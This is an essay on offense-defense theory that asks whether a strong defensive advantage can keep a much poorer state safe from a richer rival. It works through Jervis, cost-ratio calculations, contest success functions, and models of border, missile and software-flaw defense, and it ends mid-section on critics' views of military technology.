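# Offense, defense and the security of the weak: whether strong defenses can make safety independent of relative power

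## The security dilemma and the case for safety without superior power

Scholars of international relations use offense-defense theory to explain how the relative ease of attack and defense affects wars, arms races and the chances of cooperation between states. Its classic statement, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), includes the claim that small states can hold off large ones when defense has the advantage. If that is right, a state might be safe even when its rivals are more powerful.

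A small state with an economy of $50 billion a year might border a rival with an economy of $1 trillion, twenty times as large. If each spends 3 percent of its income on its armed forces, the small state spends $1.5 billion a year and its rival $30 billion. The rival can also keep replacing lost soldiers and equipment for much longer. Can the small state buy anything with its $1.5 billion that keeps it safe, whatever the rival buys?

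### Why relative power seems to decide who is safe

A government with a violent neighbor cannot call the police, as a person could, because no authority stands above states. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a higher authority rather than chaos. Promises are a poor substitute for that authority because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. A neighbor that is content with its borders today may want new ones in ten years. The political theorist Kenneth Waltz likewise argues in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* that without an external authority, no state can be sure a present friend will not become an enemy.

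So governments arm, but the steps one party takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This is the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that fear attack and gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which renews the first group's fear. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain before the First World War, however, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British government intended.

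Glaser (1997) noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Jervis's earlier writing explains why a state loses what it gained by arming when its neighbor arms in reply, but not why it ends up less safe than it was at the start. If the neighbor matches every new regiment, both sides should end up poorer but as safe as before. Part of the explanation is that leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume the neighbor knows it too, so they take its reply as proof of hostile plans. Jervis's example is Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them.

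In such a world, the obvious way for a state to be safe is to be stronger than any potential attacker. A George Washington University feature on Glaser's work (2012) explains that the more powerful a state is relative to its adversary, the better its chances of winning an arms race and then a war. Structural realists, who explain state behavior mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power, agree that states accumulate power because they can rely only on themselves. They disagree, according to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, over whether states stop when they have enough. John Mearsheimer takes the hardest line, arguing in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that only hegemony, meaning dominance over all rivals, ensures a state's security. His *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which covers 226 years of competition among great powers, still concludes that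 states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World).

The small state in the hypothetical pair cannot win that competition. The dilemma is also lopsided, because the small state's $1.5 billion of arms will hardly frighten the rival, while the rival's $30 billion frightens the small state even if the rival bought every tank with a third country in mind. Jervis says that world powers are inevitably able to harm others far more than others can harm them.

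A state's safety also depends on how hard it is to attack. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and Austria were both great powers. Britain, protected by the sea, could take a relaxed view of small wars and revolutions on the Continent because it could still stop an aggressor after its intentions became clear. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states. In the George Washington University feature, Glaser calls it "a grave mistake" to consider only power, because distance, water and nuclear weapons can all protect a state from a much richer adversary.

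### The two variables

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on two things, one of which is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. The balance depends mainly on technology and geography. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, adds social structure and alliances. He also warns that the usual terms are misleading. Because conquest is almost never easier than defense, he argues, "offense dominance" should mean only that conquest is easier than usual.

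The other variable is differentiation, the degree to which weapons or postures that protect can be told apart from those that attack. Some are clearly defensive. A fort cannot occupy anyone's land, and Russia's broad railway gauge complicated supply for any invading army, as it did for Russia's own army if it marched west. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive because they can be used only when enemy aircraft come within range. Jervis concedes most of this. He argues only that few weapons are useful solely for attack, that some are almost exclusively defensive, and that a state relying mostly on the defensive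 ones could not menace anyone.

Differentiation has three benefits in his account. States that are content with their borders can recognize one another by the weapons they buy. They get a warning when another state starts buying offensive ones. And they can agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. For a weak state, the warning is probably the most valuable benefit, because it gives time to mobilize and look for allies.

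The two variables combine into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. No state can protect itself without menacing others, and crises reward whoever strikes first. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, came close. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and states may find security policies that are compatible. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
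| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and they get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been here if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders expected short wars that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that strong defenses could have made France secure, and even Germany, which had enemies on two sides.

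For a small state with a rich neighbor, whether attack or defense has the advantage matters more than whether offensive and defensive postures can be told apart. If the postures can be told apart but attack has the advantage, the small state may see an invasion coming and still lose.

### What a dollar of defense buys

Jervis also divides the offense-defense balance into questions of cost and timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

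The danger of a crisis depends on timing. In Van Evera's numerical example, a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. This achieves little if an attacker needs three-to-one superiority to conquer, but it decides the war if the attacker needs only 1.5 to one. A rival with twenty times the wealth does not depend on surprise, since it can build its superiority in the open and attack when it likes. The weaker side's safety therefore depends on cost rather than timing. Glaser and Kaufmann later took up the question of cost in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defining the balance as a ratio of the attacker's necessary costs to the defender's.

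Jervis uses the cost question mainly to explain why some arms races stop. His argument has no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one dollar of defense offsets two dollars of attack, and the rival adds $100 million to its forces. The small state can restore its earlier safety with $50 million. If those new forces worry the rival, it can restore its own position with $25 million, and the small state's next reply costs $12.5 million. The additions keep shrinking, and the total for both sides never passes $200 million. If one dollar of defense offset only one dollar of attack, each reply would cost another $100 million and nothing would bring the race to an end.

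Jervis goes further and argues that if defense is much more potent than attack, each side can accept forces much smaller than the other's and can ignore a wide range of what the other does. This is the closest the article comes to saying that a state's safety can be independent of its relative power. But the argument assumes that neither side wants to expand. The race in the example stops because each government wants only its old level of safety back, and Jervis limits the argument to states that accept the status quo and have reasonable security requirements. A government that wants to conquer its neighbor has no reason to stop at $25 million, and if it is twenty times richer, it can keep spending for a long time.

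A formal model gives some support to the idea that the size of the defensive advantage matters. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small stock of arms is then enough to deter attack. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so a shift toward defense that stops halfway can leave them worse off.

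### What Jervis claims for small states

Jervis writes that when defense is dominant, relatively small and weak states "can hold off larger and stronger ones", or can deter them by making conquest not worth the losses and expense. He compares fortifications in some periods to the .45-caliber pistol in the American West, the "great equalizer".

The passage contains two different routes to safety. In one the attack fails. In the other it might well succeed, but the attacker decides that the price is too high. That second route depends on how badly the attacker wants the prize and how much loss it can bear, and a rival twenty times richer can probably bear a good deal. (Jervis treats nuclear weapons separately, as deterrence without any defense.)

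Natural barriers offer a plausible explanation of how a stronger side's attack can fail. At a river or a mountain range, the defender can use every soldier it can bring up to the barrier, while the attacker's troops cross a few at a time and are exposed as they do so. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan for this reason. He thought that as long as it had few roads and no railways, Russia could not bring its great superiority in numbers to bear on any point vital to the British Empire. Such a barrier limits how much of the stronger side's power reaches the fight, without making the weaker side any stronger.

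Elsewhere in the article Jervis is more cautious. He says aggression becomes "next to impossible" if defense has enough of an advantage and the states are "of roughly equal size". He repeats the condition as "roughly equal power" when he explains how states can find compatible policies in a world where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike. He also imagines a world in which every state is a self-sufficient island, which favors defenders about as much as geography can. A small army and some shore defenses would repel most invasions there, but very weak states would remain vulnerable and very large ones could still menace others.

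On the last page, however, Jervis does not repeat the condition about size. He writes that the doubly stable world has no security problems if the advantage of defense is "great enough".

These statements can all be true if the defensive advantage that counts as "enough" grows with the gap in power between the two sides. Equal states would then need a modest advantage and unequal ones a larger one, and the island world would not provide enough for the very weakest. But Jervis never says how fast the requirement grows, or whether any real defense has met it at twenty to one. His longer examples do not help much because they mostly set great powers against each other: the European powers in 1914 and 1939, the United States and Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union. Glaser, defending Jervis against the charge that he overlooks power, correctly replies that Jervis explicitly says both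 power and the offense-defense variables matter, but this leaves open how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

### Bounded and full decoupling, and what security leaves out

Security decouples from relative power when changing the ratio of resources between two sides does not change whether the weaker side is safe. This decoupling can be bounded, holding only up to some ratio, or full, holding at any ratio.

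In the naval negotiations between the world wars, Japan and the United States both thought that a weaker navy could be safe if the gap was not too large. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. An American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases while Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the treaty did not limit in number, wore it down. One Japanese diplomat called this "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". But the margin was narrow. In 1930 Japan asked for 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers. The United States offered 60 percent, which Japan's spokesman said would make an American attack possible. American naval officers agreed that a ratio of ten to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. Both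 sides therefore put the limit somewhere below two to one.

Van Evera offers a general way to express such limits. One of his measures of the offense-defense balance is the advantage in resources that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. If that ratio is finite, a state's safety is independent of relative power only up to that ratio. The small state in the hypothetical pair needs a ratio above twenty, and a higher one if its rival has friends, since the attacker's resources include those of everyone who might join the attack. Jervis thinks it next to impossible for all states to be able to hold off several neighbors alone, and he calls the expectation of allies almost a necessary condition for states' security requirements to be compatible.

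The definition of security matters as much as the offense-defense ratio. In the narrow sense, security is a low chance of being conquered, destroyed or subjugated by another party, but many people have meant more by it. Herz lists being "dominated" among the things groups fear, and that can happen without an invasion. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who in 1930 extended the word to the world's respect for a nation and the maintenance of its economic interests. Security in that sense is competitive almost by definition, because one country's leadership means another's subordination, so even strong defenses cannot provide it to every country at once.

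Security in the narrow sense does not include influence, the ability to shape what others do. A state may be impossible to invade and still have little say over its trade, its alliances or the rules it lives under. Jervis expects strong defenses to leave more room for nonmilitary pressure, because states would face fewer restraints on using other instruments if force were unusable. He adds that these instruments are rarely powerful enough to threaten the vital interests of "a major state", but he does not say the same of minor states.

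## How much stronger a defense must be to protect the weaker side

Glaser and Kaufmann proposed a cost ratio that can be used to calculate, at least in theory, how large a defensive advantage a small state needs. The balance, B, is the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory divided by the amount the defender has spent on its deployed forces. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker needs to spend $3 million to win, B is 3.

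This definition keeps the balance separate from relative power. B is what an attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender has spent, and relative power determines whether the attacker has the resources to do so. The attacker's prospects therefore depend on its relative power divided by B. An attacker with six times its target's resources does no better when B is 6 than an attacker with equal resources does when B is 1.

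### The condition for safety

Neither side spends its whole income on a war, so the calculation must also allow for effort. Let P be the attacker's resources divided by the defender's, a the share of its resources that the attacker devotes to the contest, and d the share that the defender devotes. For every dollar of the defender's income, the attacker has P dollars. The attacker therefore spends P × a while the defender spends d, and it needs to spend B × d to succeed. The attack fails if P × a is smaller than B × d. Dividing both sides by d gives the condition for safety:

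P × (a/d) < B

The left side is the ratio at which the two sides actually spend, and the right side is the ratio the attacker needs.

The small state has an economy of $50 billion and its rival has one of $1 trillion, so P, the ratio of the two, is 20. If both devote the same share of income to the contest, a/d is 1 and B must exceed 20 to protect the small state. A smaller advantage gives little protection. If B is 3, the rival can overcome the defense by spending three times as much as the small state. When the small state spends 5 percent of its income, or $2.5 billion, the rival needs $7.5 billion, which is only 0.75 percent of its own income.

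The small state's position improves if it cares more about the outcome than its rival. If it fears for its survival, it might spend 20 percent of its income, or $10 billion, while a rival with other commitments might refuse to spend more than 4 percent, or $40 billion. The rival then outspends it four to one instead of twenty to one, so B must exceed 4.

If the shares of income are held constant, the defensive advantage B that a weaker side needs rises in proportion to P. An advantage large enough against one opponent may therefore be far too small against another.

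A value of B that is large enough now may also be too small against the same opponent later. Suppose B is 10, comfortably above the 4 the small state needs, and the rival's economy outgrows the small state's by 10 percent a year. P then doubles in about seven years and passes 50 in a little under ten, when the rival can win by spending 4 percent of its income. Doubling B to 20 would delay that date by about seven years. The small state could gain the same seven years by spending 40 percent of its income instead of 20, but it cannot double its share many times. A growth gap of 10 percent is extreme, and at 2 percent P would take 35 years to double, but any lasting gap eventually raises P beyond what a fixed B can offset.

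A finite B therefore makes safety independent of relative power only up to a limit, B × (d/a). Full independence would require B to have no upper limit or to rise at least as fast as the attacker's lead.

### What B depends on

A single figure for B depends on several assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

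The answer can depend on what the attacker is trying to take. Suppose the small state has spent $2.5 billion on defense, and its rival could seize a border province with $5 billion but would need $50 billion to take and hold the whole country. B is then 2 for the province and 20 for conquest, so the small state might be safe from conquest and still lose the province.

An attacker also loses more than money. A government that will accept 50,000 deaths can probably attack with a cheaper force than one that will accept 500, so B is lower against it. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the utility each side loses, meaning everything it gives up, is often what matters most for strategy but is hard to measure. This is bad for weak states because the rivals with the strongest motives will tolerate the most losses, which lowers B, and will also devote the largest share of their income to the attack, which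 raises a.

The ratio also assumes that both sides spend their money and place their forces as well as they can. A defender that puts its guns in the wrong place is easier to conquer than B implies, and an attacker with poor generals needs more than Y. An estimate of B from a single war will therefore also reflect the commanders' mistakes. A cautious small state should assume that its rival will make few mistakes.

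B is also specific to a pair of states. Historians and political scientists often describe the balance for a whole system, such as nineteenth-century Europe, by which they mean something like the balance between a typical pair of states. But a small state needs to know the balance with each of its possible attackers. If B is 8 against a rival across the sea and 2 against one across a river, the state can't use the average of 5 to judge how safe it is from either.

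Unequal access to technology also makes B depend on which state is defending. An anti-tank missile that both states can buy raises B whichever of them is defending. Precision bombs that only the rival can buy lower B when the small state defends, but do not help the small state attack. Technology is also part of relative power, so it could be counted twice. The calculations in this section treat P as a ratio of incomes, so any technical lead belongs in B.

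Critics doubt that anyone can measure how much stronger a defense must be to protect the weaker side. Even so, the condition helps show how a claim of safety depends on assumptions about the attacker's aims, tolerance for losses and future growth.

### Chances instead of a threshold

The safety condition assumes that the attacker always wins above the line and always loses below it. Economists who study conflict instead use a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's spending into either a probability of winning or an expected share of what they are fighting over.

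Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these formulas. In the ratio form, the two sides' chances of success, p1 and p2, depend on the ratio of their spending, C1 and C2:

p1/p2 = (C1/C2)^m

The exponent m determines how strongly an advantage in spending affects the result. If the rival outspends the small state twenty to one, the small state's chance of success is 18 percent when m is 0.5, about 5 percent when m is 1, and about one in 8,000 when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the formula becomes a step, and the larger force always wins. The safety condition is based on this assumption, and Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published in 1916, are too.

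Hirshleifer's formula can include a defensive advantage through a coefficient that adjusts each side's spending for its effectiveness. If the defender's coefficient is B, the attacker has an even chance of winning when it outspends the defender by B to one. A small state that only just meets the safety condition therefore faces close to an even chance of conquest. It needs a margin above that condition to be secure. If its rival outspends it four to one, reducing the chance of conquest to 10 percent takes a B of about 8 when m is 3, and 36 when m is 1.

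A low m therefore gives a badly outmatched defender some hope, but it also makes proper safety very expensive for any defender. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer recalls that the economist Kenneth Boulding studied "viability", the circumstances in which a party to a conflict can guarantee its own survival against opposed force. Under the ratio form, with any ordinary value of m, no party has that guarantee, because an opponent that spends anything at all has some chance of winning.

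In the difference form, the outcome depends on the absolute difference between the two sides' spending. With a setting that Hirshleifer uses in his examples, a side that spends 5 against 100 has a 2.2 percent chance of success, and a side that spends 10 against 200 has a 0.05 percent chance, although the ratio is twenty to one in both cases. If war works this way, economic growth that doubles both budgets endangers the weaker side even though relative power has not changed, and the safety condition does not account for this.

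Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information. He thinks the difference form fits better where there are refuges, where information is imperfect, and where the winner gets tired or distracted. The difference form also allows a side that spends nothing to keep something, since finding and carrying off everything of value is costly for the victor. In one of his numerical examples, one player values the prize four times as highly as the other, who spends nothing and still keeps 6.7 percent of it. Spending nothing can be rational, but a government that gives up 93 percent of its country is not secure.

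### Why poorer sides often fight harder

The example may have seemed to favor the small state by having it spend 20 percent of its income while its rival spent 4 percent. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) gives a reason to expect such a difference. He observes that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, which he attributes to their incentive to invest relatively more in the conflict.

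*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out the equations of Hirshleifer's model. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and a contest success function in ratio form divides the pool according to how much each side fights. Each side chooses the amount of fighting that maximizes its income, taking the other's choice as given.

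In the simplest version, the pool is the sum of what both sides produce and m is 1. Suppose one side has 100 units of resources and the other has 200. Each side then puts 75 units into fighting. Both are competing for the same pool, so when they fight equally hard, one more unit of fighting brings each side the same gain and the same loss of production, and they stop at the same amount. Those 75 units are 75 percent of the poorer side's resources and 37.5 percent of the richer side's. The remaining 150 units go into production, and each side ends up with an income of 75.

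When one side has twenty times the other's resources, the poorer side cannot match its rival even by putting everything it has into fighting. The richer side puts in about 18 percent of its resources, which is 3.6 times the poorer side's total. The difference in effort thus reduces a lead of twenty to one in resources to 3.6 to one in spending. If those efforts stayed the same, a B of 4 would be enough to meet the safety condition.

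How much the poorer side gains depends on how decisive fighting is. Hirshleifer finds that the richer side widens its lead only when decisiveness is high enough. In the twenty-to-one example, the richer side ends with 3.6 times the poorer side's income when decisiveness (m) is 1, about 19 times when m is 3, and about 29 times, more than its original lead, when m is 4.

The paradox has some experimental support. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people, whose behavior was broadly in line with it. But the paradox fails in some other economic models, for example when two communities fight each other while rich and poor members within each community fight over the spoils.

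The paradox is less reassuring for a small state than it first appears. In the model, the two sides fight over shares of income, and neither conquers the other. A state with a rising share of regional wealth can still have foreign troops in its capital. A rival that decides the small state is vital to its interests can also raise its spending from 4 percent of its income to 8, which doubles the B that the small state needs. The small state already spends 20 percent and has much less room to increase its own spending.

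### Gaps in a thin defense

All of these calculations treat B as a constant, which it may not be. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote a definition by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones in which an attacker that must spend $3 million to defeat a defender's $1 million faces a balance of 3:1. They point out the hidden assumption that the attacker would then need $6 million to defeat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed. B can therefore change as the defender spends more, although they do not stress this.

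An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth much more than twice as much. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern frontier but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

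Their model of an invasion makes the argument exact. The version they plot has ten points on the border where the attacker might strike. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make artillery more effective. Defenders have a natural advantage in each local battle, so the attacker needs more than two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so its best plan is to spread its force evenly. The attacker's best plan is to send a full unit to as many points as it can.

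If the defender has D units in all, D/10 of a unit stands at each point. A full attacking unit loses twice that amount, and the rest of it breaks through:

force breaking through at each full point = 1 − 2 × (D/10)

Adding up the points gives the results in the table. B is the attacking force needed to get one unit through, divided by the defending force. (Garfinkel and Dafoe use the inverse of this ratio.)

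| Defending force (units) | Force that breaks through if the attacker's force is equal | Attacking force needed to get one unit through | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | No force is large enough | No upper limit |

When forces are small, growth on both sides helps the attacker, because it can fill one or two points completely while the defender is still spread thin. But the border has only ten points, so as the defender fills them, the attacker finds fewer weak places and eventually none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early stage gap exploitation and the later one defensive saturation.

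The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs some minimum number of troops for the length of its front. A much more complicated model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produces the same pattern, in which growth in both sides' forces favors first the attacker and then the defender. The Normandy landings of 1944 also fit this pattern. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so German commanders had to spread their forces over many plausible beaches. Germany could have defended all these beaches more easily if both sides had had much larger forces. With much smaller forces on both sides, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

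By an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. This 3:1 rule applies to the forces concentrated at a single point, though it is commonly misread to mean that B is 3 for the war as a whole. In the model, if the attacker needs three to one locally and the defender spreads two units over ten points, the attacker can get one unit through with a total of 2.8 units, an overall ratio of only 1.4 to one.

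### A defender that cannot afford to close the gaps

In the last row of the table, the defender has five units, enough to put half a unit at every point. At most one unit can attack any point, which is not enough to break through. A rival with a hundred units does no better than a rival with ten, because it cannot fit the extra troops into the battle. In the model, the safety of a defender that can pay for five units is fully decoupled from relative power, at least against a single assault. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not draw this conclusion about unequal states, but it follows from their formula.

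Whether the small state can afford a full defense depends on the absolute cost of covering its border, regardless of how rich its rival is. Suppose a unit costs $500 million a year. If the small state spends 3 percent of its income, it gets three units, and its rival can get one unit past them by attacking with 2.8 units, which cost $1.4 billion, or 0.14 percent of the rival's income. If the small state spends 5 percent, it gets five units, and no single assault can break through. But if a unit costs $5 billion, full coverage would take half of the small state's income, and no government could keep that up for long.

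A defender that cannot reach saturation also gains less from each unit it adds. Going from one unit to two forces the attacker to add only 0.4 of a unit, while going from four to 4.5 forces it to add five. A poor defender stays in the early part of this range, where a rich attacker can easily match each addition. Cheaper weapons may make matters worse if they let both sides expand without bringing the defender close to five units, because the force that breaks through initially grows as both sides expand.

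Geography can reduce the amount of defense a country needs. If mountains leave only three passes instead of ten open points, the defender needs 1.5 units instead of five. The protection that barriers give the weak is probably better explained by this reduction than by a general increase in B.

The immunity in the last row has a serious weakness, however, because the model covers only one round of fighting, with no reinforcements or second wave. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that extra rounds would not usually change how the balance shifts as both sides grow, though they had not explored this in depth. For a much poorer defender, extra rounds could matter a great deal. Under the model's rule for losses, a full attacking unit that fails still destroys half a unit of defenders. The defender now knows where the attack is and can bring troops from elsewhere, but ten failed assaults would destroy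 its whole force of five units, while the attacker would lose ten. Over a long war without replacements, B therefore falls back to 2, the local advantage, and a rival with a hundred units can withstand losing ten. Full coverage protects the small state from a quick conquest, but to survive a long war it must also replace its losses or persuade the rival to stop, and relative power affects its ability to do either.

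### Where no one can cover everything

Saturation is impossible against some kinds of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four properties that together produce the shift from attack to defense. An attack must fail at any point the defender fully covers, and the defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. If the defender spends less, the attacker must be able to find at least one weak point. The attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise.

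Missile defense probably lacks the second of these properties, because interceptors sometimes miss. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the missile defense literature, a ship divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a probability q of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets past has a probability h of hitting the ship, then A missiles against D interceptors produce this many expected hits:

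h × A × (1 − q)^(D/A)

With invented values of 80 percent for q and 50 percent for h, ten missiles against twenty interceptors produce 0.2 hits on average. If both sides multiply their numbers by ten, the ratio stays the same but the average rises to two hits.

Under the formula, a defender facing a much richer opponent needs even more interceptors per missile. If the attacker fires 200 missiles instead of ten, the ship needs about 800 interceptors to keep the expected hits below 0.2, so a twentyfold increase in missiles requires a fortyfold increase in interceptors. The defender could avoid this only by filling the air around the ship so completely that no missile could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and a ship can carry only so many.

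They are more hopeful about defensive drone swarms, which could hover in place, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn. They think it is plausible but far from certain that a large enough swarm could saturate the space around a target.

### Finding software flaws first

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and the software's makers and users do not. In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defender repairs everything it finds. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero days in the attacker's hands is:

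A × (N − D)/N

With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker gets 1.6 zero days on average. With five units each it gets 2.5, and with ten units each it gets none. The defender is worst off at a middle level of effort. If the defender spends five units, the attacker needs only two to expect one zero day, so B is 0.4. If the defender spends nine, the attacker needs ten.

A very rich attacker faces a limit here too, because once it has found all ten flaws, more effort gains it nothing, and it can use only the ones the defender missed. But a single flaw may be enough to get in, so a defender that has found nine of the ten is still at risk from anyone who can search thoroughly.

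The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, and that repairs therefore do little to reduce an attacker's supply of zero days. His argument holds in the model when both sides find only a small fraction of the flaws, but it weakens as the defender approaches a complete search. Defenders also do better than in the basic model if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Better tools, including AI, work like extra effort on both sides, so other things being equal they would help attackers at first and defenders later.

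The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. But each new version of a real program can contain new flaws, so the defender must keep searching to maintain saturation, and must find flaws faster than programmers add them.

Others may pay to protect the software a weak defender uses, an advantage that a small state does not have on its border. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in repairing a program as a single defender. The American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility with the Stuxnet program used four zero days in Windows. If Microsoft or anyone else had found those flaws and Microsoft had repaired them, every user who installed the repairs would have had the same protection, whatever its size. A small firm therefore does not need the budget to search common software for flaws. It must still install the repairs, and it has no other users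 to help find flaws in software that only it uses.

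## Whether the balance can be measured, and what its critics say

The calculations so far have used illustrative values of B. A government that relies on a strong defense for its survival has to estimate B for a real border and rival, and critics of offense-defense theory doubt that anyone can. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes two decades of argument in which supporters treated the theory as established and critics wrote as if it were dead or dying. Some of the objections concern the causes of war in general and would matter little to a small state, but others, if correct, mean that such a state cannot know whether it is safe.

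### Defining and measuring B

Jack Levy made the basic criticism in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). He found that writers used the same phrase to mean the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first. The balance can favor offense in one of these senses but not in another. For example, two missile forces that could destroy each other on the ground create a strong incentive to strike first, though neither could take territory. Levy also compared historians' accounts of the balance in past centuries, found that they often disagreed about the same period, and concluded that the idea was too vague to be useful in theoretical work.

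Critics also attacked later, more explicit definitions. Van Evera's includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic society and diplomacy. According to Lynn-Jones, critics replied that nobody could measure something with so many parts, and that Van Evera's main prediction becomes a tautology. The prediction that states attack more when offense dominates adds little if "offense dominance" already covers everything that makes conquest easy. Critics of Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio objected instead that it leaves out how the two sides' choices interact and mixes the balance with power and skill. In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, an exchange of letters, Glaser, Goddard and colleagues (1998) argued over both definitions.

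Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that some critics call the cost ratio inherently unmeasurable and prefer quantities that can be counted, such as the attacker's casualties per defender or per unit of territory taken. Those figures are more useful to historians than to a government in peacetime, which wants to know how much its rival would have to spend on a war that has not happened.

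Glaser and Kaufmann reply that measuring the balance is ordinary military assessment. General staffs already estimate how a campaign would go, given the forces, terrain and likely plans. A staff that can judge whether its ten brigades would hold against twenty can repeat the estimate with larger attacking forces until the defense fails, then compare the cost of the two forces. The result will be rough, but governments already rely on similarly rough estimates when they buy weapons and sign alliances.

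Lynn-Jones compares measuring the offense-defense balance to measuring inflation or the fuel economy of cars. Everyone understands what inflation is, but the official index tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy, and it misses changes in quality. Governments use it anyway because it reveals trends. Half in jest, he proposes a similar measure of the balance, based on trials at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin in California. One commander would get a fixed sum to buy any existing conventional weapons and troops at current prices, and would have to hold a position. Another would attack it with a budget that grows until the attack succeeds in, say, 70 or 90 percent of the trials. The balance for that year would be the attacker's final budget divided by the defender's.

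Measuring the balance at a 70 or 90 percent success rate for the attacker is harmless for tracking trends, but it would badly mislead a small state, which wants to know how much an attacker must spend to succeed 10 percent of the time. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula with m set at 3, the attacker needs about 4.3 times as much money to win 90 percent of the time as to win 10 percent. If the balance measured at Fort Irwin were 6 at the 90 percent mark, a defender could keep its risk to 10 percent only against a rival that spent less than 1.4 times as much as it did.

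The exercise also isolates technology, holding constant most of what differs between one border and another, and assumes that both commanders can buy the same equipment. Lynn-Jones defended this narrow, worldwide version of the balance in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995), partly by arguing that new technology spreads fairly quickly. By 2001 he thought that scholars should stop looking for "the" balance. He distinguished a worldwide balance set by technology, a broader one that also counts geography and domestic structure, a balance between two particular states, and another between two states that depends mainly on their military skill. This concession helps a weaker side, which doesn't need a worldwide figure.

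### Railroads, guns and tanks

Most offense-defense theorists hold that inventions that improve mobility help attackers, who have to move, and that those that improve firepower help defenders, who can wait under cover. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, challenged this view by examining four developments since 1850: railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons.

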